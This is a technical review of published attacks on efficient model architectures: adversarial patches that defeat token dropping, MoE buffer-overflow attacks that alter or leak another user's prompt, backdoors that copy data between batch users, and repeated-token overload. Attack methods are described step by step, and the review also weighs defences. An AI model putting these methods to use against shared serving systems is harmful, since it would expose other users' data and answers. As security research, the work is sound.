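An attacker often can't change pixels between a robot's camera and its computer. Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues therefore trained a single visible patch that works on any image in *SlowFormer* (2023). The patch was usually 64 × 64 pixels (8% of the image) and placed in the top-left corner. For A-ViT and AdaViT, they trained it by reversing the loss terms that train the model to save computation. For ATS, they trained it to spread the classification token's attention evenly.

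Training the patch requires white-box access to the model, and a patch trained on one model does not transfer to another. The table shows the effect on ImageNet.

| Method and model | GFLOPs without dropping | Normal GFLOPs | GFLOPs with patch | Share of saving removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT, ViT-Tiny | 1.26 | 0.87 | 1.26 | 100% | 71.4% → 4.7% |
| A-ViT, ViT-Small | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 99% | 78.8% → 2.3% |
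| ATS, ViT-Tiny | 1.3 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 35% | 70.3% → 1.2% |
| ATS, ViT-Small | 4.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 60% | 79.2% → 1.0% |
| ATS, ViT-Base | 17.6 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 52% | 81.3% → 0.2% |
| AdaViT, ViT-Small | 4.6 | 2.25 | 3.2 | 40% | 77.3% → 0.4% |

(The GFLOPs listed for ViT-Base would give 56%, not 52%.) To find AdaViT's maximum computation, Navaneet and colleagues enlarged the patch to cover the whole image. Computation reached only 4.18 GFLOPs. Relative to that maximum, the normal-sized patch undid 49% of AdaViT's reduction in computation.

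Accuracy collapsed because the training objective did not include the correct label. When Navaneet and colleagues added a term for the correct label, the patch for A-ViT on ViT-Tiny still removed 92% of the compute saving and left accuracy at 68.5%. Ordinary adversarial patches, which are trained only to cause wrong answers, mostly reduced computation. One lowered the computation of ATS on ViT-Tiny from 0.84 to 0.61 GFLOPs, probably because the model attended to the patch and dropped more of the other tokens.

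Much smaller patches also reduced A-ViT's compute saving. A patch covering 2% of the image removed 90% of the saving on ViT-Tiny and 78% on ViT-Small, and lowered accuracy to 17.4% and 39.5%, respectively. A patch the size of a single token, 0.5% of the image, removed 27% of the saving on ViT-Tiny and 16% on ViT-Small.

The share of the saving that an attack cancels can understate the attack's effect on a very efficient model. On the simple photographs of CIFAR-10, A-ViT cut ViT-Tiny's computation from 1.26 to 0.11 GFLOPs. The patch raised it to 0.58 GFLOPs, which cancelled only 41% of the saving but was more than five times A-ViT's computation without the patch.

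Navaneet and colleagues suggest that an attack could add 20 watts to the power use of a delivery robot that draws about 100 watts, assuming that two computers of almost 20 watts each handle its vision. They did not measure power, and their results support a smaller increase. If the two computers draw 40 watts when the model drops no tokens, and power is proportional to computation, the largest increase in the table, for A-ViT on ViT-Tiny, would be 40 × (1.26 − 0.87) / 1.26, or about 12 watts. That would shorten the battery life by about 11%. Delay may matter less here, and Navaneet and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of the paper that engineers should design settings such as the camera's frame rate for the worst case anyway.

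### Caps, retraining and filtering

Yehezkel and colleagues tested a cap on how many tokens each block may keep, equal to the average number that block used on a separate set of images. When an image exceeded the cap, the model dropped either the lowest-scoring tokens or random ones. Dropping the lowest-scoring tokens left accuracy on clean images unchanged or 0.3 percentage points higher, while random dropping lowered it by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

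Under attack, the cap reduced ATS's compute from 4.20 GFLOPs to 3.17 with score-based dropping and 3.04 with random dropping, both close to the normal 3.09. AdaViT's compute fell from 3.27 to 2.36 with score-based dropping and 2.16 with random dropping. A-ViT's fell from 4.60 to 3.95 with score-based dropping and 3.57, its normal level, with random dropping. The paper does not explain why score-based dropping left A-ViT so far above the average when the cap was set at the average.

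Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) object in *MOAT* that the cap may also reduce accuracy on complex images that need more tokens than average. The average accuracy figures could hide such a loss.

In SlowFormer, Navaneet and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence. They pasted patches from a collection onto the training images, adding a new patch to the collection five times per pass through the data. With A-ViT on ViT-Tiny, this lowered the computation under attack from 1.26 to 1.01 GFLOPs, so the patch removed about a third of the saving instead of all of it. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.7% to 65.8%. They do not report the retrained model's accuracy or computation on clean images, so it is unclear whether the defence makes either worse.

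*MOAT* proposes filtering the image instead of changing the model. The filter resizes each image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, smooths it and compresses it as a JPEG. On DeiT-Small with ATS, DeSparsify removed 60.6% of the saving without the filter and 7.5% with it. The filter also lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 76.5%, and on the smaller DeiT-Tiny from 79.0% to 67.4%. These losses make it hard to recommend. In the same tests, DeiT-Tiny without token dropping reached 78.8% with 1.23 GFLOPs. It was more accurate than the filtered DeiT-Small, used less than half the computation, and was not exposed to attacks on token dropping.

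### Attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and gives them to a language model with the user's text. Developers often drop or merge some of the image tokens to save computation. The attacks on this step published in 2026 mainly change the model's answers. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) describes two of them. CAGE concentrates on the tokens likely to survive, so it can work even if the attacker does not know how many the model keeps. CAA manipulates the ranking that determines which tokens survive. If a model always keeps the same number of tokens, this kind of attack cannot increase the computation, but it can push out the tokens that the model needs to answer correctly.

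Dropping tokens can also protect a model. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the image tokens furthest from the language model's own representations. They report that this made models less prone to hallucinations and to jailbreaks (inputs that get around safety training). The security effect of dropping tokens therefore seems to depend on how the model chooses which ones to drop.

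Attackers can increase a vision-language model's computation more by making its answers longer. The latency-attack survey by Gu and colleagues includes "verbose images" designed to do this.

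## Filling an expert's buffer to change another user's answer

The altered images in the last two sections affect only how a network processes those images. In an MoE layer with limited expert capacity, one user's tokens can affect another user's answer, because both users' tokens compete for the same places in an expert's buffer. Hayes and colleagues used this competition to change Mixtral's answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1 without altering the question. They first had to give Mixtral a capacity limit, which it does not normally have.

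The attack is named after the buffer overflow, a software bug in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The resemblance is loose, since a full expert in an MoE layer skips the excess tokens and overwrites nothing.

Suppose a batch contains two sequences of two tokens, with the attacker's sequence first, and the model has two experts with room for two tokens each. The router sends each token to one expert, and it scores expert 1 highest for all four tokens. The attacker's tokens fill expert 1, so the implementation either drops the victim's tokens or sends them to expert 2. If the attacker had sent tokens for which the router scored expert 2 highest, expert 1 would have processed both of the victim's tokens.

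### The demonstration on Mixtral

Hayes and colleagues used a batch of eight sequences with 12 tokens each, or 96 tokens. The victim's sequence, "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", came last, and the attacker wrote the other seven. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so with C = 1.6 the capacity formula gives

B_e = round(2 × 1.6 × 96 / 8) = round(38.4) = 38

An even spread would put 24 tokens in each expert, so a buffer of 38 leaves room for moderate imbalance. Adding the limit alone did not change the model's answer to the prompt.

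The attacker's 84 tokens start as random picks from Mixtral's vocabulary of 32,000. In each of 1,000 rounds, the search replaces five tokens in each of the seven sequences, runs the batch, and computes for the victim's prompt

L = p(correct answer) − p(likeliest wrong answer)

The search keeps the new tokens if they give the lowest L so far. Otherwise it goes back to the best previous set and tries other replacements. If "2" has a probability of 24% and "1" has 20%, L is 0.04. The answer changes once L falls below zero.

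At the start, the second expert's buffer was already full, with 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. An even spread would have put only 21 of the attacker's tokens there. By round 60, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, which pushed out the victim's token. Its removal also changed which experts were chosen in later layers and, according to Hayes and colleagues, was enough to make "1" the most likely answer.

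The original answer was also easy to overturn. Hayes and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. On the unattacked prompt, it gave "2" a probability of only 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The same disturbance might not change the answer of a model that gives its top choice a probability close to 100%.

### Capacity, position and other prompts

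Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack with different capacities. The buffer sizes below follow from the formula.

| C | Places per expert | Share of the batch that fits in one expert | Did the answer become wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | 20% | Yes |
| 1.6 | 38 | 40% | Yes |
| 2 | 48 | 50% | No |
| 2.4 | 58 | 60% | No |
| 3.2 | 77 | 80% | No |
| 4 | 96 | 100% | No |

An overflow is impossible only in the last row of the table. The attacker has 84 tokens, enough to fill a buffer of 48, 58 or 77 places if nearly all of them go to the same expert. The failures from C = 2 upwards therefore show only that this search found no suitable tokens. Hayes and colleagues expect random search to be extremely inefficient and suggest that attacks guided by gradients would do better. In the first row, eight experts with 19 places each have room for 152 of the 192 assignments, so the layer must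 drop or redirect at least 40 even without an attacker.

When the victim's sequence came first in the batch instead of last, the attack failed. Coming first does not fully protect a sequence, though, because vanilla routing assigns every token's first choice before any second choices. Suppose each token in the small example goes to two experts, and one of the victim's tokens has expert 1 as its first choice and expert 2 as its second. If expert 2 is the first choice of both the attacker's tokens, they fill its buffer in the first round, and the victim's token gets only one of its two experts.

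An attacker rarely knows what someone else will ask, so Hayes and colleagues also tried the finished batch on two other sums. The model still answered 2+2 correctly, although the probability of the right answer fell by 1.5%. For 4+4 it answered 4 instead of 8, and the probability of the right answer fell by 1.8%. They call this evidence anecdotal, and both prompts differ from the original only in their digits. If the attack transferred reliably, an attacker could block the experts that a model prefers for arithmetic or translation and harm whoever else was in the batch.

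In another version, the search tried to keep the victim's tokens out of one chosen expert, regardless of how this affected the answer. The target was the third expert in the first MoE layer, which initially processed six of the victim's 12 tokens. Within 28 rounds, the attacker's tokens had displaced all six. This version needs white-box access, because the attacker has to see which tokens reach the expert. It also used a buffer of 20 places, fewer than the average load of 24.

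### How far this is from a real service

Hayes and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop as a proof of concept in a toy setting. The main attack is black-box in that it doesn't use the model's weights, but besides control over the batch, it requires the probabilities of the victim's answer after every change the search makes. A public service would not show these to another customer. An attacker would therefore have to know the prompt in advance, submit it from their own account to prepare the batch, and then get that batch grouped with the victim's request.

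The capacity limit is also an unlikely choice for a deployed language model. Hayes and colleagues warn that a buffer this small would almost certainly worsen answers to longer prompts. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports the damage from similar limits without any attacker. The tested model averaged 64.0 on eight benchmarks with no limit, but when later tokens lost their places to earlier ones, as in vanilla routing, the average fell to 60.8 at C = 2 and 55.1 at C = 1.5. An operator would probably notice a nine-point loss and change the routing for that reason alone.

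### What each mitigation costs

Hayes and colleagues tested four mitigations, and their attack failed against each. The attack's search was weak, so these failures are little evidence that the mitigations that only make an overflow harder would stop a stronger attack.

Shuffling the batch takes almost no computation and stops the attacker from controlling the order of the sequences. However, if the attacker supplies seven of eight sequences, the victim's still comes last in one batch out of eight on average. For sensitive queries, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the batch twice in different orders and investigating any large difference between the answers. This doubles the computation needed for inference, and ordinary crowding could cause false alarms.

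A larger C makes each buffer harder to fill, but overflow is impossible only if C is at least n/k, which is 4 for Mixtral. At that value, three quarters of the reserved space would stay empty.

The operator can also pick experts at random, with probabilities that follow the router's scores, instead of always taking the top k. The attacker then can't be sure which buffers to fill, although an expert with a high score is still a likely pick and therefore a good target. Random selection also sometimes leaves out the expert most useful for the input. With the four scores used earlier to explain top-k routing (1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5), drawing two different experts this way would leave out the highest-scoring one about 10% of the time.

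Removing the buffer limit stops the attack. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that it fails on unmodified Mixtral, which has no such limit. But without a limit, overloaded experts can delay the whole batch.

He and colleagues also tested a method that ignores token order, in which a full expert keeps the tokens with the highest router scores for that expert and drops the rest. This preserved much more accuracy, with an average of 64.0 at C = 2 and 63.1 at C = 1.5. It would stop an attacker who relies on coming first, but the victim's tokens would still compete with other users' tokens. An attacker who finds tokens with very high scores for an expert could displace the victim's from any position in the batch.

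### Which systems still drop tokens

Large language models have mostly moved away from capacity limits at inference. He et al. write that existing MoE models often run without dropping tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model drops no tokens in training or inference. During training, DeepSeek's engineers adjust a bias on each expert's score to steer tokens away from overloaded experts. During inference, they place extra copies of busy experts on other GPUs.

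*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a widely used training library that processes every token by default but still offers an optional mode with fixed expert capacities. That mode makes memory use predictable, which helps early in training, when the router still distributes tokens badly. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026), which concerns trillion-parameter training, analyses experts that rank the tokens offered to them and keep only a fixed number. Dropping tokens in training does not expose one customer to another, but an operator could deploy the trained model with the same limits.

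Limits are more common in vision models. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that vision MoE models typically have them, and gives Google's V-MoE and Microsoft's Swin-MoE as examples. One reason is that fixed buffer sizes suit the compilers that prepare models for AI chips. V-MoE can even run with C far below 1 to skip unimportant parts of an image.

Operators of language models could also bring back limits on how many tokens each expert accepts to speed up inference. He and colleagues found that the busiest expert in a model called OLMoE received more than seven times the average load. When they imposed a limit on the instruction-following version of Mixtral and let its less busy experts take on extra tokens, inference became 1.85 times as fast and average performance rose by 0.2%. These results give operators a good reason to add the kind of limit that Hayes and colleagues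 had to add themselves.

### Shared batches without full buffers

Other ways of saving time can make one user's routing depend on another's even without a capacity limit. While a model is generating text, the time an MoE layer takes depends largely on how many different experts the GPU has to fetch from memory. If a model has 128 experts and each token uses eight, a batch of 16 tokens would activate about 82 experts if routing were even. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by giving each token only its first few choices, then filling its remaining places with lower-ranked experts that the GPU is already fetching for other tokens. This cut MoE-layer time by 39% on Qwen3-30B and 15% on the larger Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *XShare* (2026) also takes the whole batch into account when choosing experts.

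Each token keeps its first few experts whatever else is in the batch, which limits the harm a hostile user could do. This protection is weaker when fewer experts are guaranteed. With only the first three experts, Qwen3-235B scored 5.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 68.5 normally. Sharing other tokens' experts raised the score to 63.4. With five guaranteed experts, the model scored 53.5 without sharing and 66.1 with it. An attacker who filled most of a batch with tokens that need different experts from the victim's could, in principle, push the victim's results towards the lower scores. Oncescu and colleagues measured performance on ordinary benchmark questions, so the size of that risk is unknown.

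### Later attacks and tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the Mixtral experiment. The closest follow-up, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), uses competition for places in an expert's buffer to recover a victim's text instead of changing the victim's answer.

Zou and colleagues use overflow to hide a backdoor in a vision model. The attacker publishes a model in which an early MoE layer assigns any image with a certain visual pattern to a class of the attacker's choice. A deeper MoE layer cancels this effect, but only while its experts process all their tokens. The attacker also supplies a configuration that gives this deeper layer a high capacity for small batches and a low one for large batches. Under heavy load, its buffers overflow, the cancellation fails, and the backdoor becomes active.

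In tests on two image collections, one of traffic signs, the pattern produced the attacker's chosen class in 76 to 87% of cases with large batches and less than 9% with small ones. Four standard backdoor defences failed to detect it, since testers normally run them on single images or small batches. Unlike the attack on Mixtral, this one requires no control over other users' requests, because the operator's own traffic causes the overflow, but the operator must accept the supplied configuration. Keeping the deeper layer's capacity high for every batch size should also prevent the backdoor from activating.

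Evidence from ordinary serving is limited. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested in vLLM whether the other requests in a batch affect a model's refusals. Across 14,250 records, it found no overall effect from the mix of requests, but the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. The experimenters could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 answers that changed, 28 became less safe. The test did not try to fill experts' buffers, so it does not show whether the attack by Hayes and colleagues would work in practice.

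A more general defence is to prove, before deployment, that no user's input can affect another's output. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built a program that does this by labelling each user's data and following the labels through every operation in a model. Of 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, it proved 361 free of such influence, found a leak in 269, and gave neither result for the other 1,050.

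The leaks came from compressing numbers to eight bits on a scale set by the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. One user's extreme value can therefore make the rounding coarser for everyone, though Küchler and colleagues think this may be hard to exploit. Each proof covers only one fixed set of input sizes, so an operator has to check every variant in use. The program also can't yet handle models in which the sizes of intermediate results depend on the data. In an MoE layer without a capacity limit, the number of tokens per expert depends on the data, so the program may be unable to certify this design, even though it stops the overflow attack.

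## Recovering another user's prompt from routing ties

Hayes and colleagues used competition for places in an expert's buffer to change another user's answer. The same competition can also reveal what that user wrote. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov, Hayes and Carlini used it to recover 996 of 1,000 secret words. They ran the attack on the first two layers of Mixtral, after replacing its router with a different kind, and with far more control over the server than any customer would have.

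### Experts that choose their tokens

The attack exploits expert-choice routing, which Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*. Instead of each token picking its experts, as in top-k routing, each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch by their router scores and takes the K highest:

K = BLγ / N

B is the number of sequences in the batch, L is their length in tokens, N is the number of experts, and γ is the average number of experts per token. γ takes the place of kC in the earlier capacity formula. Every expert gets exactly K tokens, so the load is always even, but a token may get several experts or none. In one of Zhou and colleagues' models, most tokens had one or two experts, 23% had three or four, and about 3% had more. A model with expert-choice routing also needed less than half as many training steps as one with top-2 routing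 to predict text equally well.

Suppose an attacker and a victim each have two tokens in a batch, there are two experts, and γ is 1. Each expert then takes K = 2 × 2 × 1 / 2 = 2 tokens. Each token's scores for the two experts add up to 1. The attacker's tokens score 0.9 and 0.3 for expert 1, and the victim's score 0.6 and 0.4. Expert 1 takes the tokens that score 0.9 and 0.6, and expert 2 takes the other two. Now the attacker replaces the second token with one that scores 0.7 for expert 1. Expert 1 takes both of the attacker's tokens, so the victim's first token moves to expert 2 even though the victim's input hasn't changed.

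The victim's tokens also help determine which experts process the attacker's tokens, and the attacker can see the resulting output.

### What a tie reveals

A token's vector at the first MoE layer depends only on that token and the ones before it in the same sequence. Two users who begin with the same text therefore produce the same vectors and router scores until their texts differ.

Suppose an attacker knows that a secret word begins with "th" and wants the next letter. The attacker submits "th" followed by a guess. If the guess is right, it has the same score as the secret letter for every expert. To check whether the scores match, the attacker arranges the batch so that one expert has only one place left for these two tokens. If the secret letter scores 0.62 for that expert, a guess that scores 0.70 gets the place and a guess that scores 0.58 does not, whatever the order of the batch.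 A guess that scores 0.62 ties, and the software gives the place to whichever token comes first. The attacker therefore sends the batch twice, once with the guess before the victim's message and once with it after, to see whether the order changes which token gets the place.

| Guess's score compared with the secret token's | Position of the guess | Result for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | First | Kept |
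| Higher | Second | Kept |
| Lower | First | Dropped |
| Lower | Second | Dropped |
| Equal | First | Kept |
| Equal | Second | Dropped |

Only a correct guess gives different results in the two orders. (The paper labels the last column "Target token", but the entries fit the attacker's guess, since the place goes to the higher score.) The attacker needs to see only the output for their own sequence.

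### Preparing the batch

The attacker fills the rest of the batch with text, including one long padding sequence that increases the capacity of every expert. The software extends all sequences to the length of the longest, so this sequence raises the padded length L and, with it, the expert capacity K. The filler positions get a score of zero and do not compete for places. The victim's tokens are therefore less likely to lose their places before the test begins.

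Blocking sequences contain tokens that score very high for the chosen expert and fill its places until only one remains for the secret token and the guess. The attacker finds these sequences in advance with a local copy of the model. The probe contains the part of the secret that the attacker already knows, followed by the guess.

The experiments used batches of 32 sequences and γ = 1, so each of Mixtral's eight experts had K = 4L places. Padding lengths of 20 to 60 tokens gave each expert 80 to 240 places. More places protect the victim's tokens but take more blocking tokens to fill, and long blocking sequences also contain ordinary tokens that disturb the routing. A padding length of 40 worked best.

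The attacker cannot calculate exactly how many places to block, because the unknown text after the secret token in the victim's message may occupy some of them. The attacker therefore tries each possible position in turn.

### Confirming a prompt and recovering one

An attacker who has a complete candidate for the prompt can check it with two queries. The attacker needs to test only the last token, because its vector reflects all the text before it. The attacker can also calculate that token's position in the buffer, because if the candidate is correct, the attacker knows everything in the batch. If the victim's prompt is likely to be one of 50 standard messages, 100 queries are enough to try them all.

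Recovering an unknown prompt takes much longer. For each of the prompt's M tokens, the attacker may have to try each of the V tokens in the vocabulary at M positions, so the number of guesses grows as O(VM²). Each guess takes two queries. A five-letter word with 27 possible characters needs at most 27 × 5 × 5 = 675 guesses. A 100-token prompt drawn from Mixtral's full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could need 320 million guesses.

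The attacker must also work out from the probe's output whether the chosen expert processed the guess. A change in the output could have another cause, such as a rounding error or an earlier token of the probe losing its place in a different expert. In a model with several layers, attention spreads these effects to later tokens. To tell these causes apart, the attacker uses the local copy to compute the output for every routing path, meaning every combination of experts that could process the token, and finds the path whose output matches the probe's.

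Each expert either processes a token or does not, so D layers of N experts allow 2^(DN) possible paths. Two layers of eight experts have 2^16, or 65,536. Mixtral's 32 layers of eight experts would have 2^256, a 78-digit number and too many for any computer to try.

Even with two layers, Yona and colleagues estimated the likely path and searched only the 2,517 paths that differed from it in at most four of the 16 decisions. They skipped the search when the two outputs were nearly the same. In the full model, the same limit would still leave about 178 million paths, and the estimate would have to be right about at least 252 of the 256 decisions.

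They suggest several ways to make the attack more efficient. A language model could propose likely next tokens, so the attacker would rarely have to try the whole vocabulary, and a binary search could find the position in the buffer faster. Attacking the last MoE layer instead of the first might remove the need to track paths, because no attention layer follows it. However, the guess and the secret token would then have to pass through every earlier layer in the same way for their scores to match. Nobody seems to have shown that these ideas work together on a full model.

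### The test on Mixtral

The secret messages were the 1,000 most common English words, split into single letters. The attack recovered 4,833 of the 4,838 letters. Of the five it missed, one was in a four-letter word and the other four were spread over three of the ten nine-letter words. It recovered all seven longer words in full, but only 17 words in the test had more than eight letters, so the results are weak evidence about longer messages.

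Recovering each letter took about 100 queries to the target model. The 99.9% success rate depended partly on retries. For each letter, the attack tried combinations of six padding lengths and the eight experts in the first layer until one succeeded.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is currently infeasible against real systems and that their threat model gives the attacker unrealistic capabilities. The attacker controls each sequence's position in the batch. To recover a single word, the attacker needs the victim's message to appear in the same batch as the attacker's text hundreds of times. The attacker also has a copy of the model's weights, knows the length of the message, and sees the numerical scores behind the probe's output, whereas many services return only text.

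Restricting the guesses to lowercase letters and the space character made the search far easier. Mixtral would receive an ordinary prompt as tokens from its full vocabulary, many of them whole words or parts of words.

Yona and colleagues also had to round some values to five digits to produce ties. Floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results for the same text, which would break a tie between a correct guess and the secret token. The paper is inconsistent about which values were rounded. The main text mentions "router weights", while a parameter list in the appendix mentions the outputs of the attention layer. The published code rounds the routing weights, which are the probabilities that the softmax computes from the router's scores, and a comment in the code calls this a simplifying assumption. The code agrees with the main text if "router weights" means these probabilities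 and not the router's learned parameters. An operator would have no obvious reason to add this rounding, and it can also create false ties between different tokens whose probabilities are very close.

When scores tie, the leak depends on how the software sorts them. Yona and colleagues used PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. In the version they tested, the function that picks the highest values kept ties in a predictable order when it had more than 32 values to sort. For shorter lists it used a different sorting method that did not keep ties in a predictable order, and on CPUs the order of ties was inconsistent.

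### Whether deployed models route this way

There is no public evidence that any deployed language model uses expert-choice routing across users. Yona and colleagues had to add it to Mixtral. Oncescu and colleagues report that the prominent open-weight models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all let each token pick its own experts. Companies with closed models rarely publish their routing methods, so some of them could be using expert-choice routing.

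Küchler and colleagues say that isolation between users is already broken in "some widely used" MoE designs. The experiments they cite do not support so strong a claim, because one added a capacity limit to Mixtral and the other replaced its router.

Expert-choice routing fits badly with the way most language models generate text, because an expert has to compare all the tokens before it picks any, and a model that generates one token at a time has not yet produced the later ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the original paper, along with trouble when batches are small. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the method unsuitable for such models for the same reason, and lists its uses in vision models, image generators and multimodal models, and in deciding which tokens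 skip an attention layer.

Routing can avoid the need for future tokens by letting each expert choose among the current tokens of different sequences. Zhou and colleagues suggested something similar, with the tokens of one sequence placed in separate groups. However, this makes users' tokens compete for experts at every step. Sun and colleagues note that this kind of routing raises privacy and safety concerns when different customers share a batch.

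Diffusion language models fill in or revise many positions at once, so they do not have to wait for later tokens. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes expert-choice routing for them. If such models become common, their exposure to this attack will depend on whether each expert selects from one user's tokens or from all users' tokens.

Methods that save time by choosing experts for the whole batch, such as that of Oncescu and colleagues, could also make one user's output depend on another user's tokens in top-k models. *BASE* (2026), a newer method, limits the number of experts loaded for the batch and selects them by their estimated effect on the layer's output. With such methods, an attacker could, in principle, infer from their own output which experts another user's token needed. This would reveal the token less directly than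 a tie does, and these methods do not use the tie-breaking rule that the attack exploits.

### Keeping users independent

Yona and colleagues recommend, as a first step, that operators keep different users' data independent within a batch. If one user's text cannot affect how the model processes another's, the attacker's output contains no information about the victim. With expert-choice routing, each expert would have to choose among only one user's tokens. That could work for a prompt or an image. But during generation, each sequence contributes only one new token at a time, so an expert would have no other tokens to compare it with.

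Sun and colleagues avoid comparing tokens with each other once the model is trained. During training, they keep a running average of the score that a token needs to be among an expert's top choices. The trained model uses this average as a fixed threshold, and an expert processes every token that scores above it, so one user's token cannot displace another's.

Sun and colleagues developed the method to make text generation possible, not to protect privacy, but the independence seems to reduce accuracy very little. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) was 2.620 with thresholds, 2.621 with expert-choice routing and 2.687 with top-k routing. However, thresholds no longer fix the load on each expert, and in their experiments they also used a capacity limit to avoid running out of GPU memory. If an operator kept such a limit in service,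 users could again compete for space on the experts.

Yona and colleagues also suggest adding randomness to the expert capacity, the order of the batch, the input or the routing. This would disrupt an attack that needs such a carefully arranged batch, but random order alone gives weak protection. In the example with one remaining place, a wrong guess would still either always get the place or never get it, while a correct guess would get it about half the time. With ten queries per guess instead of two, the attacker would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of mistaking a correct guess for a wrong one.

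Changing how the software breaks ties would not remove the leak. With each wrong guess, an attacker still learns whether the secret token's score is higher or lower than the guessed token's, which narrows the possibilities. Yona and colleagues suspect that an attacker could use this information even without ties.

### Backdoors that copy data between users

An attacker who supplies the model can move data between users without MoE routing. Küchler and colleagues built backdoors into ordinary transformers that move data from one user's place in the batch to another's. When the attacker's prompt begins with a secret trigger, a few added operations replace the attacker's output with the victim's, or the victim's output with the attacker's. Because these operations copy memory directly, they work every time the trigger activates them. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model with more than 4,000 operations,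 the two backdoors together added 19 operations and increased the 5.7-gigabyte file by 8 kilobytes.

Copying an output does not reveal the prompt that led to it, so Küchler and colleagues altered the weights of selected layers so that the trigger made the model repeat the victim's question in its answer. They tested this with 100 prompts on each of three models. With the best choice of layers and wording, the question appeared in 93% of outputs from Gemma-2B, 100% from Qwen2-VL-2B and 99% from Apertus-8B, compared with 5 to 8% from the unaltered models.

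The backdoor requires no guessing or local search, but the operator has to install the tampered model. Küchler and colleagues consider the main risk to be third parties who convert models to other formats or upload modified versions to public repositories. The attacker also does not control who else is in the batch, so the backdoor is better suited to eavesdropping on whoever is there than on a particular person.

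Their defence is the labelling program, which they also ran on models from Hugging Face. Recording exactly which users influenced each value would take too much memory, so the program stores only the lowest and highest labels of the users who could have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 3 has the pair (3, 3), while one that depends on users 3 and 5 has (3, 5). If an output's two labels differ, data may have passed between users. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check.

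If the program supports all the model's operations, it should be able to detect the dependence that expert-choice routing creates, because each expert always takes K tokens regardless of the data. It does not check for leaks through timing or other hardware effects, such as the traces of expert use that *MoEcho* (2025) uses to infer private prompts.

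## Repeated tokens that overload one GPU

Slowing a server down takes far less control than reading another user's prompt. Huang and colleagues developed RepetitionCurse, an attack whose prompt repeats one token thousands of times. The attacker needs no copy of the model, runs no search, and doesn't have to know whether the service uses an MoE model. The repeated tokens all go to the same few experts, so under expert parallelism the other GPUs have to wait for the ones that hold those experts. On eight GPUs, the attack made Mixtral's time to first token up to 2.48 times as long.

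### Why identical tokens go to the same experts

A router can normally send the same word to different experts in different sentences, because attention makes the word's vector depend on the text before it. Repeating one token removes this variation, because an attention layer gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from itself and the tokens before it. If those vectors are identical, their average is the same vector, whatever the weights. In Mixtral and Qwen3, a token's position affects only the weights, so if a prompt contained only 10,000 copies of one token, all its vectors in any given layer would be identical, and each router would make the same choice 10,000 times.

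A real prompt also contains the operator's system prompt and the markers that chat software adds, so the copies' vectors differ slightly, but this seems to matter little. Huang and colleagues tested prompts of 100 to 16,000 tokens with five system prompts on Mixtral and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that uses 8 of 128 experts per token. The choice of experts was about equally concentrated at every length and with every system prompt.

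They attribute the attack to inputs unlike the training data, but a router can behave this way without being badly trained. In *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied untrained models with random weights. The router spread tokens over the experts when the tokens' vectors were diverse, but the routing collapsed as the vectors became alike.

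Training may also explain why many different tokens, when repeated, go to the same experts. Huang and colleagues went through the whole vocabulary and counted, for each expert, how many tokens would send it more than 90% of a repetitive prompt. In the first three layers and the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, these tokens were spread fairly evenly over the experts. In the layers between, most of them went to a small group, roughly as many experts as the router picks per token. Huang and colleagues suspect that these experts act as a fallback for input that doesn't resemble anything meaningful. They did not test this, but an operator can use the pattern to find the vulnerable experts before an attack.

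### How uneven the load can become

Suppose D GPUs hold E_d experts each, and every one of T tokens picks k experts. That makes kT assignments, so an even share is kT/D per GPU. A single token can give one GPU at most k assignments, because it only makes k, and at most E_d, because it picks each expert no more than once. The busiest GPU therefore gets at most T × min(k, E_d) assignments. Dividing this by the even share gives

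maximum imbalance = min(k, E_d) / (k / D)

With Mixtral on eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert and k is 2, so the maximum is 1 / (2/8) = 4. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, each GPU holds 16 experts, which can include all eight that a token chooses, so the maximum is 8 / (8/8) = 8. On 32 GPUs, each holds only four experts, so the maximum is 4 / (8/32) = 16.

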